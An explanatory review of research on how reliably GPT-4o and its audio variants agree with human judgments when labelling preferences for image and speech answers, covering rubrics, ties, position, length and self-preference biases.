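*MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o's predecessor, on images from 14 datasets. When choosing between two answers, GPT-4V matched the human verdict 77.3% of the time with ties excluded and 63.6% with ties included. Its scores from 1 to 5 had a correlation of only 0.490 with human scores. A percentage and a correlation aren't directly comparable, but GPT-4V also did better at choosing than at scoring in two other checks. Human reviewers accepted 79.3% of its choices and 69.9% of its scores. When the researchers repeated each judgment six times, more than half of the runs gave the same result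 for 67.5% of the pairs and 61.1% of the scores.

In a similar comparison, *Judge Anything* (Pu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o made the same choice as people (first answer, second answer or tie) in 73.0% of 200 pairs of text answers about images. It gave exactly the same score from 1 to 5 as people only 46.5% of the time. Part of this gap arises because guesses match more often with three options than with five. If judges used all options equally often, the chance-corrected agreement would be about 0.60 for choices and 0.33 for scores, still a clear difference.

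Adding a rubric with six general criteria lowered GPT-4o's agreement on image pairs to 68.0%, and a checklist written for each question lowered it to 67.3%. Exact score agreement stayed at 46.5% with the rubric and rose to 48.3% with the checklist. These figures may not be directly comparable, because the decimals in the published results suggest that the rubric figures average six verdicts per pair.

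The effect on scoring is clearer across all five tasks with text answers, which cover text, video and audio as well as images. An audio version of GPT-4o judged some of the material with sound. The correlation between GPT-4o's scores and human scores rose from 0.461 without a rubric to 0.576 with one and 0.623 with a checklist. So criteria seem to help GPT-4o score answers, which rubric labels depend on, even though they don't help it choose between answers.

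### How far does the contrast carry over to rubric labels?

A preference label depends only on which answer scores higher. If a person gives the two bicycle descriptions 4 and 2, and GPT-4o gives them 5 and 3, they disagree on both scores but agree on which description is better. Measuring exact score agreement therefore understates the quality of rubric scores as preference labels.

The size of the scoring errors is more informative. Across those five tasks, GPT-4o's scores without a rubric were off by 0.92 points on average. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution around the human scores, their standard deviation σ is about 1.15. For two answers whose human scores differ by d points, the probability that GPT-4o ranks them correctly is then

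P = Φ(d / (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. This gives 73% for a one-point difference, 89% for two points and 97% for three. The real figures would be higher if GPT-4o is simply too generous to both answers, since that error cancels out, and lower if its whole-number scores often tie. Even so, the calculation shows how one judge can look mediocre on close pairs and excellent on lopsided ones such as those in PointRubric.

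Some direct evidence even favours scoring answers separately over comparing them. Li and colleagues tested a version of LLaVA-Critic for each method on VL-RewardBench. The scoring version reached 52.9% and the comparing version 47.4%. The scoring version was 9.1 points better on hallucination, while the comparing version did better on reasoning.

GPT-4o agreed with people on 79.9% of 1,247 VL-RewardBench pairs when it scored each answer separately, according to an appendix to *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026). The researchers warn against comparing this with the published 65.4% because the protocols differ. With the same method, Meta's small Llama-3.2-11B-Vision reached 76.6%, up from roughly 38% in earlier reports, which suggests that the method accounts for much of the gain. This may be because Li and colleagues selected pairs for the benchmark on which models fail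 when they see both answers together, and scoring the answers separately avoids that problem.

The contrast therefore carries over only weakly. Single scores are unreliable, but subtracting one from another removes part of the error, and pairs with a large score difference can still get the right label. None of these studies tested a weighted list of yes-or-no criteria on images, so that method's effect on GPT-4o's agreement with people is unknown.

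### What accounts for the spread?

Difficulty is the largest factor. Li and colleagues also gave the judges randomly drawn pairs with the same mix of tasks, and the Gemini models scored above 95%, compared with 67.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro on the selected pairs. GPT-4o was within two points of Gemini 1.5 Pro there, so it would presumably also score much higher on random pairs. Scores in everyday use would probably be below 95%, because the rejected answers in one of the source datasets were made by inserting errors into correct descriptions, and those errors are likely to be easier to spot than a good model's mistakes.

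The same judge can agree with people more or less often depending on how many of the pairs are hard. Suppose a judge is right on 95% of easy pairs and 66% of hard ones. Its agreement with people is 89% when 20% of the pairs are hard, and about 81% when 50% are.

Having a known correct answer also helps, but mainly when GPT-4o can see it. In *Taming the Untamed* (2025), GPT-4o compared models' answers with the correct ones, and two knowledgeable reviewers accepted 92.6% of its verdicts. The reviewers saw each verdict before judging it, which tends to raise agreement. In Multimodal RewardBench, the answer key determined many labels, but GPT-4o never saw it. Its accuracy ranged from 58.8% on hateful memes to 87.2% on short visual questions.

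A judge that checks only the final answer can miss flawed reasoning. In the knowledge and mathematics parts, Yasunaga and colleagues removed 40% of the remaining examples because experts found flaws in the reasoning behind a correct final answer. A request such as "describe this image" may have no reference answer to check against.

Agreement also depends on the type of criterion, but the pattern from text doesn't hold for images. On text, PointRubric found that GPT-4o and the annotator agreed most on factual criteria and explicit constraints. On images, Multimodal RewardBench found that GPT-4o did worse when one answer was correct and the other wrong (62.6%) than when people preferred one of two equally correct or incorrect answers (69.0%). All eight models in that comparison show the same pattern. Checking a fact in a picture requires seeing it, so "no invented detail" may be one of the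 least reliable criteria in an image rubric, even though it is written as a hard rule.

A judge can also agree with people without using the picture. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4V only the text for a sample of 425 pairs. Leaving out ties, it matched the human choice 86.8% of the time, compared with 87.8% when it also had a written description of the image. The description had a larger effect on its scores, raising their correlation with human scores from 0.299 to 0.435. Evidently, a judge can recognize many bad answers from the text alone because they are vague or poorly reasoned. It can't detect an invented cat in an otherwise fluent description that way, so high agreement on ordinary pairs is weak evidence that it would catch such an error.

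Adding images may lower agreement. In *BrowserArena* (2025), which compares AI agents that use websites, GPT-4o matched human choices 79% of the time with text logs alone, 68% with logs and screen recordings, and 48% with recordings alone. This is weak evidence that adding recordings hurts, because with only 25 tasks, the drop from 79% to 68% amounts to about three tasks.

How often people agree with each other explains less of the spread. Yasunaga and colleagues report that all three annotators agreed on whether an answer was correct in 75% of cases. When three annotators split on a yes-or-no question, one of the three pairs still agrees, so two annotators agreed about 83% of the time on average. That is close to the 85% implied by the kappa in VL-RewardBench. GPT-4o's 66% on both the general pairs and VL-RewardBench is well below either figure. Both teams discarded disputed or ambiguous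 pairs, so people would probably agree more often on those that remained.

The ceiling also depends on the instructions. Annotators agreed unanimously on correctness only 61% of the time until Yasunaga and colleagues told them to concentrate on major errors and omissions. Some had been objecting to ambiguous points, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The ceiling may matter more in ordinary data, where nobody has removed such cases. GPT-4V, for example, had already reached it on the general instructions in VLFeedback.

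### What should a user expect on ordinary pairs?

No established figure exists for how often GPT-4o agrees with people when it scores unfiltered answers about images against a weighted rubric. The closest is the 73.0% agreement that Pu and colleagues found for direct choices without a rubric. With 200 pairs, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 79%. The 83% from the Omni-Preference audit is higher, but it covers only pairs on which GPT-4o-mini and a second judge had already agreed.

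A reasonable working assumption is that GPT-4o agrees with people on 70% to 80% of pairs where people have a clear preference. This range is an estimate from different methods and datasets, not a measured result. Agreement may be closer to 65% if the two answers come from similarly good models and differ in one visual detail. Agreement above 90% is plausible when one answer is plainly bad or GPT-4o has a correct answer to compare against.

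## Can GPT-4o judge answers that depend on sound?

GPT-4o can judge answers that depend on sound reasonably well when the evidence it needs is in text. It is much worse at judging how a voice sounds, and its audio versions scored close to chance in several tests of this. How far to trust a label therefore depends on which of three tasks GPT-4o performed.

To mark a written answer about a recording, such as "a dog barks twice, then a door slams", GPT-4o usually checks whether it matches a known correct answer, with both given as text. To judge what a spoken reply says, for instance whether a voice assistant gives the right opening hours, GPT-4o needs only a transcript, though an audio version can also work from the recording. The hardest task is to judge how a reply sounds, such as whether it stresses the right word or suits the caller's mood. For that, the judge needs the recording, or at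 least a written description of the voice.

A transcript leaves out paralinguistic evidence such as tone of voice. Suppose a caller says "Great, another transfer" cheerfully in one call and through gritted teeth in another. An apology suits only the second call, but the transcripts are identical. A judge that reads only the transcripts has no basis for preferring different replies, so if it is consistent, it will misjudge one of the two calls.

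*AHELM* (2025), a benchmark for models that take audio and text as input, shows that some questions depend on sound more than others. It includes three systems that transcribe a recording and pass the text to the ordinary GPT-4o. These systems outscored all others on an emotion test built from lines of the sitcom *Friends*, because the words often reveal the emotion. They ranked in the lower half on a sarcasm test. On describing everyday sounds, they averaged 1.1 to 1.3 points out of 5, while the audio versions of GPT-4o averaged 1.8 to 1.9.

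### Marking written answers about a recording

*AHELM* also uses GPT-4o as the judge for open-ended answers. The judge receives a reference answer and a model's answer, but no audio, and scores how well they match from 1 (completely inaccurate or unrelated) to 5 (fully accurate). The researchers chose a text judge because it is cheaper and because an audio model would sometimes have to score its own answers.

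To check the judge, four people scored 197 answers with the same rubric, one person per answer. GPT-4o gave exactly the same score 50.8% of the time and came within one point 83.8% of the time. The paper reports a kappa of 83.8% in the appendix and 83.3% in the main text, but neither matches its own table of scores. The 83.8% may be the within-one rate copied by mistake. Recalculated from the table, kappa is 0.39 if all disagreements count equally, 0.59 if they count in proportion to their size, and 0.74 if they count by the square of their size. The 0.74 is respectable, but it comes from the most generous of the three weightings.

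The same table gives a rough idea of how well GPT-4o's scores would work as preference labels. When people gave two of the 197 answers different scores, GPT-4o put them in the same order as people did 76% of the time, scored them equally 15% of the time and reversed them 9% of the time. When people's scores were one point apart, it got the order right 62% of the time and reversed it 15% of the time. It did worst in the middle of the scale. When people gave one answer a 3 and the other a 4, it got the order right 36% of the time and reversed it 35% of the time. Most of these pairs are answers to different questions, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the size of the problem.

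Agreement was far higher in *HAVE-Bench*, which tests models on questions that combine images and sound. The researchers sampled 450 items and collected answers from three models, for 1,350 judgments in total. Two annotators independently marked each answer right or wrong. GPT-4o agreed with the annotators 97.1% of the time (a kappa of 0.94), nearly as often as they agreed with each other (97.9%). On open-ended questions, the two figures were 96.5% and 98.0%.

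The simpler scale explains part of the gap between 51% and 97%. If AHELM's scores of 4 and 5 count as right and the rest as wrong, agreement rises to 72%, or to 87% if 3 also counts as right. Much of the rest of the gap probably comes from the answers themselves. A HAVE-Bench question might be how many animals in the picture could make a sound, and the reference answer can be a single word, such as "two". A description of a street recording can be right about the traffic, vague about the voices and wrong about the siren, which leaves more room for disagreement.

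In the open-ended part of HAVE-Bench, GPT-4o received only the question, the answer and the reference, while the annotators also had the image and the audio or its transcript. Their high agreement suggests that the missing recording rarely mattered for such short questions. It would matter for longer answers, where GPT-4o can't check details missing from the reference, as with Ding and colleagues' video answers. Right-or-wrong marks also produce a preference only when one answer is right and the other wrong, so they can't rank the more complete of two correct descriptions higher.

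### Judging what a spoken reply says

The best evidence on spoken replies comes from *Audio Judge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025), which tested the December 2024 snapshot of gpt-4o-audio-preview ("GPT-4o-Audio" in this section). The researchers took conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people read two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. They kept the conversations that would also work as speech and used a synthesizer to turn the questions and answers into audio. The reference label was still the reader's original vote. They gave GPT-4o-Audio the recordings and told it to judge only the content and ignore the quality of the voice.

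On a sample of 1,000 pairs, GPT-4o-Audio's ranking of the chatbots had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order. Adding four solved examples and joining the clips into longer recordings raised this to 0.93. On the full set of 7,800 pairs, the correlation was 0.973. But GPT-4o-Audio matched the human verdict (first answer, second answer or tie) on only 55.6% of those pairs, where guessing would give 33%.

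Processing speech caused little of that error. The same model matched 57.3% of the votes when it read the original text and 53.0% when it read automatic transcripts of the recordings. Manakul and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between its results on the transcripts and on the audio. Background noise also had a limited effect. When the noise was nearly as strong as the speech, the model kept 73% to 93% of its verdicts, depending on the verdict. An audio judge therefore works about as well as a text judge for judging content. Many of the remaining mismatches may come from the votes, because each vote records one person's preference.

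Some of the errors are systematic. People called a tie in about 20% of the data. When one transcript in a tied pair was at least five tokens longer, GPT-4o-Audio chose the longer reply more often than the shorter one, despite a prompt to disregard length. It also favored the reply it received first, but it kept the same verdict in 89.8% of pairs when the researchers reversed the order.

### Why the ranking can be right when many labels are wrong

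Mistakes that fall equally on all systems cancel out in a ranking, as noted earlier, and a simple model shows how far this goes. Suppose system A gives the better reply in a share q of its comparisons with system B, and the judge picks the better reply with probability p, whichever system wrote it. The judge will then prefer A in a share

½ + (2p − 1)(q − ½)

of comparisons. If A is really better 60% of the time and the judge is right 70% of the time, A wins 54% of the judge's verdicts. That is less than 60% but still more than half. Over 1,000 comparisons, A comes out ahead with a probability of more than 99%, even though about 300 of the labels are wrong. Over 50 comparisons, the probability is only about 71%.

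An accuracy of 70% is realistic. GPT-4o-Audio matched people's judgments on 55.6% of the data overall, and 20% of the data were ties, so it agreed with people on at most about 70% of the pairs in which they had a preference. A benchmark for reward models uses each label separately, so errors don't cancel out as they can in a ranking. A correlation of 0.97 between rankings is therefore compatible with wrong labels on three pairs in ten.

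The ranking itself also fails if the mistakes favour one system. Suppose B's replies are longer, and the judge is right 80% of the time when B is better but only 60% of the time when A is better. Its overall accuracy is still 68%, but A now wins only 44% of the verdicts and falls behind B. Manakul and colleagues say the correlation was high partly because the preference for length did not favour particular chatbots in their data. That may not hold when developers compare a model that gives long replies with one that gives short replies.

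### Do text preferences still hold when the text is read aloud?

Researchers often make preference data for speech by converting text from an existing dataset to speech and keeping the original labels. Audio-HH-RLHF does this with the prompts in HH-RLHF, a text dataset from Anthropic in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two chatbot answers. The method is very cheap because nobody has to listen to the audio, but it assumes that people would have made the same choices if they had listened.

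Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly tested this assumption in *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026). They took 100 prompts from PRISM, a dataset of live conversations with chatbots. Each prompt had two answers, which a synthesizer read aloud in one neutral voice. Of 106 recruits, 94 passed an attention check. About half of those 94 read the answers and the rest listened. Each person rated up to 20 pairs on a slider from 1 to 100, which gave about nine ratings per answer in each medium. The answer with the higher average rating counted as the winner.

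Readers and listeners preferred the same answer for only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would produce. Some of the disagreement is noise, because each score averages just nine ratings. The reliability of those averages was 0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio, on a scale where 1 means no noise. If the differences between two answers were equally reliable, two groups using the same medium would pick the same winner about 76% to 80% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, since two answers to one prompt tend to be closer in quality than answers in general. Still, 53% is low enough to suggest that listening changed many preferences. Agreement rose when Broukhim and colleagues counted only pairs with a clear winner in both media, so close pairs account for much of the mismatch.

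Listeners chose a winner on smaller rating differences than readers did, 28 points on average compared with 42. Longer answers got higher ratings in both media, but the effect was about 30% weaker in audio. Both groups rated the second answer somewhat higher than the first. The effect of the medium varied from prompt to prompt, so there was no overall shift that a developer could correct for.

This is a problem for Audio-HH-RLHF, but the study doesn't measure how serious it is. Its participants mainly read the conversation and heard the answers, whereas the prompts in Audio-HH-RLHF are spoken. If a model gets a spoken question and replies in writing, the old label is still a comparison of two written answers. The assumption is easier to defend in that case, but much weaker if the replies are also spoken. The text labels were already imperfect, since Broukhim and colleagues cite only 63% agreement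 for annotations of helpfulness and harmlessness. The same caution applies to the votes that Manakul and colleagues carried over from Chatbot Arena.

The study's findings on AI ratings are more favourable. Broukhim and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the text and GPT-4o-Audio-Preview rate the recordings, each ten times per prompt. The models' average ratings differed from the human averages by 14.3 points for text and 12.3 for audio. Comparisons with PRISM's original ratings imply that both models rated answers about 10 points higher than the study's participants did. Much of the error could therefore cancel when a developer subtracts one answer's rating from the other's.

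AI ratings also predicted how closely human raters would agree on an item. Broukhim and colleagues conclude that such ratings can help sort out ambiguous pairs and in some cases replace human ones. This supports using GPT-4o-Audio to judge spoken content, where it could replace labels carried over from text. The findings provide little evidence about whether it can judge delivery, because every answer in the main study used the same neutral voice.

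### Judging how a reply sounds

Manakul and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-Audio simple listening tasks, with about 200 pairs of clips for each. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would give 50%. For the second column of results, they added four solved examples and joined the clips into continuous recordings. For three of the tasks, they also had the model score each clip separately from 1 to 5 and then compared the scores.

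| Question | GPT-4o-Audio, plain prompt | With examples and joined clips | Separate scores, plain prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the pronunciations of a word match? | 46.0 | 66.5 | – | 69.5 |
| Which clip is faster? | 46.9 | 55.3 | – | 77.8 |
| Is it the same speaker? | 61.5 | 70.0 | – | 83.0 |
| Which English clip sounds more natural? | 70.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 71.0 |
| Which Mandarin clip has better quality? | 70.5 | 74.5 | 46.5 | 78.0 |
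| Which Thai clip has better pronunciation? | 65.5 | 64.0 | 51.5 | 77.5 |

The model did as well as people at picking the more natural English clip, and with careful prompting it did nearly as well as them at matching pronunciations. It remained poor at comparing speed. For 49.2% of pairs, it chose the second clip as faster in both orders, so those answers depended only on position.

The results most relevant to rubric labels are those where GPT-4o-Audio scored each clip separately. These scores were no better than guessing on all three tasks, and adding examples raised their accuracy to 59% at best. Equal scores counted as half right, so frequent ties may have pulled the results toward 50%. The instructions also asked for one overall score, not a verdict on each of several criteria. Even so, separate scoring worked much better for images. GPT-4o agreed with people about four times in five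 when it scored hard image answers separately, while GPT-4o-Audio lost nearly all its ability to rank speech when it couldn't compare the clips directly.

GPT-4o's rankings of whole systems are again more reliable than its individual judgments, though less reliable than its rankings for content. Manakul and colleagues used 508 human judgments to compare 13 voice systems on instructions such as telling a bedtime story in a whisper. GPT-4o-Audio's ranking had a correlation of 0.73 with the human one. The correlation was 0.85 when three GPT-4o-Audio judges, prompted separately for wording, expression and technical quality, received examples and voted on each pair. The paper's headline figure of 0.91 is for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. GPT-4o-Audio was also one of the 13 systems it ranked, so self-preference may have affected its ranking.

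### Pairs with no better answer

A judge of speech also has to recognize when two clips are equally good. Jeon, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *PARAPAIRAUDIOBENCH*, built 5,175 pairs of recordings around five criteria. In one pair, for example, the judge decides which speaker is whispering. In nearly half of the pairs, both clips meet the criterion or neither does, so the right verdict is a tie. The researchers presented each pair to GPT-4o Audio in both orders. Six people judged 50 pairs per criterion. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

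| Criterion | GPT-4o Audio: one clip better | GPT-4o Audio: ties | People: one clip better | People: ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 69.0 | 3.8 | 86.0 | 85.3 |
| Emphasis | 74.5 | 15.3 | 95.3 | 76.0 |
| Age | 61.0 | 8.7 | 66.7 | 38.7 |
| Gender | 65.3 | 13.2 | 86.0 | 75.3 |
| Speaking rate | 77.6 | no ties | 91.0 | no ties |

Averaged over the five criteria, GPT-4o Audio was right 46.4% of the time and people 79.2%. Ties account for much of the gap. When one clip was better, the model identified it in 61% to 78% of pairs, well below human accuracy on most criteria but usually better than a coin toss. When neither was better, it almost always named a winner anyway. In a preference dataset, these false winners would look the same as real ones. A developer could remove many of them by discarding pairs where the verdict changes when the clips are swapped, but this would miss pairs where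 the model makes the same groundless choice in both orders.

In the benchmark's style comparisons, GPT-4o Audio scored 66.2% when the two recordings had the same wording and 26.4% when the wording differed. Jeon and colleagues conclude that the models they tested rely heavily on the words when judging style. That may be true, but ties were also less common among the pairs with the same wording. GPT-4o Audio got only about 27 of the 720 style ties right, so it could not have reached 66.2% on those pairs otherwise. People's scores for same and different wording exactly match their scores for non-ties and ties, which suggests that most pairs with the same wording are non-ties and most pairs with different wording are ties. If so, most of the 40-point gap reflects the model's failure on ties.

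The result on emphasis was the reverse, with 34.9% on identical wording and 53.4% on different wording. Two recordings of the same sentence may differ only in the stress on a single word, and the model often missed that difference.

### Does the judge use the voice when it chooses a reply?

Detecting an emotion is only useful to a judge if the emotion affects its choice. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, tested this with recordings like the two versions of "Great, another transfer". They synthesized each of 189 sentences with two different emotions and wrote a suitable reply for each emotion. The judge received one recording and had to choose which of the two replies fitted it. Because both recordings of a sentence had the same words, a judge that ignored the voice could do no better than 50% overall.

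GPT-4o chose correctly 54.2% of the time. Prompting it to attend to emotion and prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech) made no real difference, at 53.8%. In an easier version, the judge received both recordings and had to match them with the two replies. With 189 items, GPT-4o's score of 57.1% is barely distinguishable from guessing. A harder test used whole conversations in which the caller became frustrated at different points, and the right reply depended on what had gone wrong. GPT-4o scored between 46.7% and 51.6% on the four versions of this test. GPT-4o-mini scored between 45.3% and 55.4% across all the tests.

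Miller and colleagues list these judges simply as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both are presumably audio versions.

The recordings contained detectable emotional cues, so poor synthesis can't explain the result. Five people took each test and scored between 62% and 100% on the single sentences and between 88% and 92% on the conversations. Gemini 3 Pro matched the recordings to the replies 91.0% of the time when told to attend to the voice, but its score fell to 65.3% when it had only one recording. The test is a strong argument against using GPT-4o to label whether a reply suits the speaker's tone. It also shows that a judge that does well on an easier comparison may still miss the same cue in ordinary use.

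### Labels and descriptions in the prompt

If the judge can't use the voice reliably, a developer might give it a written description instead. Park, Chan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, using the ordinary GPT-4o (the November 2024 snapshot) and 240 clips of actors expressing eight emotions. GPT-4o had to name the emotion from a transcript, details about the speaker and phrases such as "mean pitch is high". It was right 19% of the time. Without the acoustic phrases it was right 13% of the time, about what guessing would give.

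When the description included a separate emotion classifier's label, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 80%, exactly the classifier's own accuracy. When the researchers replaced that label with a wrong one, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped to zero. It had copied the label and made almost no use of the rest of the description. A reference label made this way is only as reliable as the program that described the sound, and calling it GPT-4o's judgment hides where it came from. This is one reason it matters that Omni-Preference's method for presenting audio to its judges is unknown.

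The tests with actual recordings used a different OpenAI model, gpt-audio-1.5, so they aren't direct evidence about GPT-4o. Without a hint, that model named the right emotion for 29% of the clips. When a hint in the rubric gave a wrong emotion, the model repeated it 99% of the time. When the same false label came after the question, the model repeated it 45% of the time. The model could identify the language almost perfectly from the audio, and on that task it followed false labels in only 10% to 27% of cases. Park and colleagues found the same pattern in other judges, which often copied false emotion labels but mostly rejected false language labels.

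Rubrics for speech can easily contain such hints. A criterion like "the reply acknowledges the caller's anger" implies that the caller is angry. If a model wrote that criterion from a transcript and the caller was joking, a judge that follows the rubric will reward the wrong reply, and giving the judge the recording may not correct the error.

### Louder, richer and happier speech

Judges may also respond to features of a recording that have little to do with the quality they are assessing. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested six speech judges by changing one feature at a time. Two were Gemini models, and four were specialized judges built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni. Because none was a GPT-4o model, the results suggest what to test for in GPT-4o-Audio but don't show how it behaves.

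Five of the judges could compare two clips. The table shows how often they preferred the changed clip on average, with ties counted as half, alongside the preferences of 15 listeners.

| Change | Judges (%) | Listeners (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder | 57.8 | 61.2 |
| Same meaning in richer wording | 70.7 | 54.7 |
| Happy instead of neutral | 53.1 | 40.7 |
| Sad instead of neutral | 40.3 | 21.7 |

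People liked louder clips at least as much as the judges did, so setting all clips to the same volume before judging would remove that preference, but using human labels wouldn't. The judges differed most clearly from people in preferring richer wording. Huo and colleagues tested whether duration alone explained this by adding silence to the shorter clip or repeating its words, but neither change made the judges prefer that clip. GPT-4o-Audio's preference for longer replies may likewise be a preference for more content, since Manakul and colleagues measured length in words and word fragments, not seconds. The human figures are rough because the listeners heard only 60 different pairs, 12 of which tested loudness.

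When a change in volume or delivery altered a judge's verdict, the explanation rarely mentioned the change and mostly repeated general terms from the rubric. A reviewer who reads the explanation without playing the recordings could easily accept a verdict that depended on volume alone.

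## Does a rubric remove the judge's biases?

A rubric removes order bias if GPT-4o scores each answer separately, because it never sees the two answers together. A rubric can also weaken several other biases, but length, self-preference and run-to-run variation can still influence the scores. It doesn't correct a judge that misreads the picture, and the choice of criteria and weights can reverse a label even when the judge has made no mistake.

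### What a rubric improves

A judge asked "Which description is better?" has to decide what "better" means. A rubric replaces that question with narrower ones that a person can check. If a label looks wrong, a reviewer can find the criterion responsible. In the bicycle example, a reviewer who sees that answer B earned 3 points for "no invented detail" can check that score just by looking for the cat in the image.

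A good rubric can make a judge much more accurate. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of text answers, with yes-or-no criteria that experts wrote for each prompt. GPT-4o-mini picked the better answer in 40.2% of pairs without a rubric and in 73.4% with the experts' rubrics. The gain would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, because the researchers chose difficult ones, including pairs in which the worse answer was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone.

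For images, *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested checklists tailored to each prompt. Strong models write each checklist. Every item has a criterion, a reference (the fact a correct answer should contain) and a weight from 1 to 3. The judge scores each item 0, 0.5 or 1. The data pipeline repeats this scoring three times and uses the median. The answer's total is the weighted sum of its item scores.

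The table gives the accuracy of their judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, on five benchmarks, as percentages with ties excluded.

| Benchmark | No rubric | With rubric | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench | 75.8 | 82.1 | +6.2 |
| VL-RewardBench | 65.5 | 73.5 | +8.0 |
| MLLM-as-a-Judge | 70.7 | 69.1 | −1.6 |
| VisionArena-Battle | 74.1 | 75.5 | +1.4 |
| WildVision-Battle | 72.5 | 73.9 | +1.4 |
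| Average | 71.7 | 74.8 | +3.1 |

Most of the gain comes from the first two benchmarks, where many pairs contain one answer with a definite error. On the other three, the average rose only from 72.4% to 72.9%. Reasoning step by step without a rubric lowered the overall average to 69.2%, so longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the improvement. The references may explain part of it. If a stronger model has already written that the saddle is empty, the judge can compare two texts instead of inspecting the photograph.

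Yu and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o, so the three-point gain can't be assumed to apply to it. Pu and colleagues did test it, and found that rubrics brought its scores closer to human scores but didn't improve its direct choices between image answers. Any judge can use the same design of prompt-specific criteria, written references and repeated scoring, but the benefit for GPT-4o would need to be measured separately.

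### How reliable is one yes-or-no verdict?

Splitting a judgment into small questions helps only if the judge answers them well. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 3,486 individual criteria for text answers, such as whether an answer follows a required order. The November 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 84.4% on the easy criteria and 56.0% on the hard ones. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on met and unmet criteria, so a judge that always answers "met" scores 50%.

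These figures understate GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary criteria, because Pan and colleagues discarded every checklist criterion on which four judges initially agreed. Of the remaining criteria, the easy set contains those on which the judges agreed at a second look, and the hard set contains those they still disputed, which two reasoning models then settled. In a sample of 160 criteria, people agreed with 85% of the resulting labels, so some of GPT-4o's apparent errors may be errors in the benchmark.

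GPT-4o did best on criteria about style and tone, at 79.0%, and worst on ordering, at 61.3%. A criterion with an objective answer can still be hard for the judge. A short program can often check a word limit or a required format more reliably than the judge can.

Even a low error rate per criterion can produce a much higher error rate per comparison. The bicycle pair needs eight verdicts, and A should win by 8 to 7. If GPT-4o is right on 90% of single criteria and its errors are independent, A wins 71% of the time, B wins 22%, and they tie 7%.

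Strictness also varies between judges. Pan and colleagues had three models check the same answers against full checklists without giving reasons. GPT-4o marked 80% of the constraints as satisfied, while GPT-5.1 marked only 55%. When the models checked one criterion at a time and gave reasons, the range across all three narrowed to 62% to 74%. In *Autorubric* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash was more lenient than Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 75% of their 600 disagreements. These two judges agreed least on the criteria with the lowest weight (a kappa of 0.48, compared with 0.57 and 0.53 for the higher weights), which can decide between two responses with close scores.

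### Position, length and self-preference

Reversing the order of two answers changed about 10% of GPT-4o-Audio's direct comparisons. Scoring each answer separately prevents this error because each score depends only on the prompt, that answer and the rubric, as Liu and Wang (2026) point out in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*.

A different kind of position bias remains. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) shows that models choosing from a list of score descriptions favor certain positions in the list. Much of this bias cancels out when the model scores both answers with the same list, but it can also push their scores together and create ties. Shuffling the options helps, and for most models a few random orders are enough. The bias differs between models, so developers would have to measure it for GPT-4o.

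A rubric's criteria can introduce length bias. A longer description mentions more objects, so it tends to score higher on completeness, and it loses points for an invented object only if the judge notices. GPT-4o-Audio tended to choose the longer reply even in pairs that people had called ties. Those were direct comparisons, however, so the size of the effect on GPT-4o's rubric scores for images is unknown.

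There is also evidence that a rubric can prevent these biases. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found neither length bias nor a preference for related models when judges graded exam answers against a rubric. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges agreed less with each other. However, the official answer accounted for nearly all of the rubric's effect, and a request to describe a photograph usually has no official answer. For such requests, a common precaution against length bias is to pair answers of similar length.

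A judge can also show self-preference when it uses a rubric, because it may favor its own style even without another answer to compare. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on HealthBench, which has rubrics for medical questions. Google's small Gemma-4B overrated its own answers by nearly 11 points, while Meta's Llama models showed no strong preference for themselves or their family. The bias was comparatively low on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify. Because the results varied so much between models, neither is a good estimate of GPT-4o's bias.

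The usual way to reduce a judge's bias toward its own answers is to leave out answers from the judge and related models. Taking both answers in a pair from the same model also helps, since any bias toward that model then raises both scores. The risk of a biased comparison is greatest when one answer comes from GPT-4o and the other from another company's model.

### Ties and repeated runs

Coarse scores produce many ties, especially when both answers are decent. Suppose each answer has an independent 80% chance of meeting each of the four criteria in the bicycle rubric. Two such answers get the same total 23% of the time. At 90%, they tie 45% of the time. A lenient judge produces more ties because it marks more criteria as met. Even on *AHELM*'s five-point scale, GPT-4o gave both answers the same score 15% of the time when people saw a difference.

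Liu and Wang reduce ties by scoring in two stages. Mandatory rules earn 0 or 1, while looser principles earn 0 to 100. If H is the number of rules met, P the number of principles and s the score for each principle, the total is

S = H + (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_P) / (101 × P)

The second part always stays below 1, so the principles affect the preference only when both answers meet the same number of rules. With this method, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave tied scores on about 5% of 41,388 text pairs and contradicted the existing label on another 20%. A finer scale therefore prevents most ties, but it can turn a one-point difference in "clarity" into a preference that people wouldn't share. Discarding pairs with small margins avoids such arbitrary labels but also removes many of the hard pairs.

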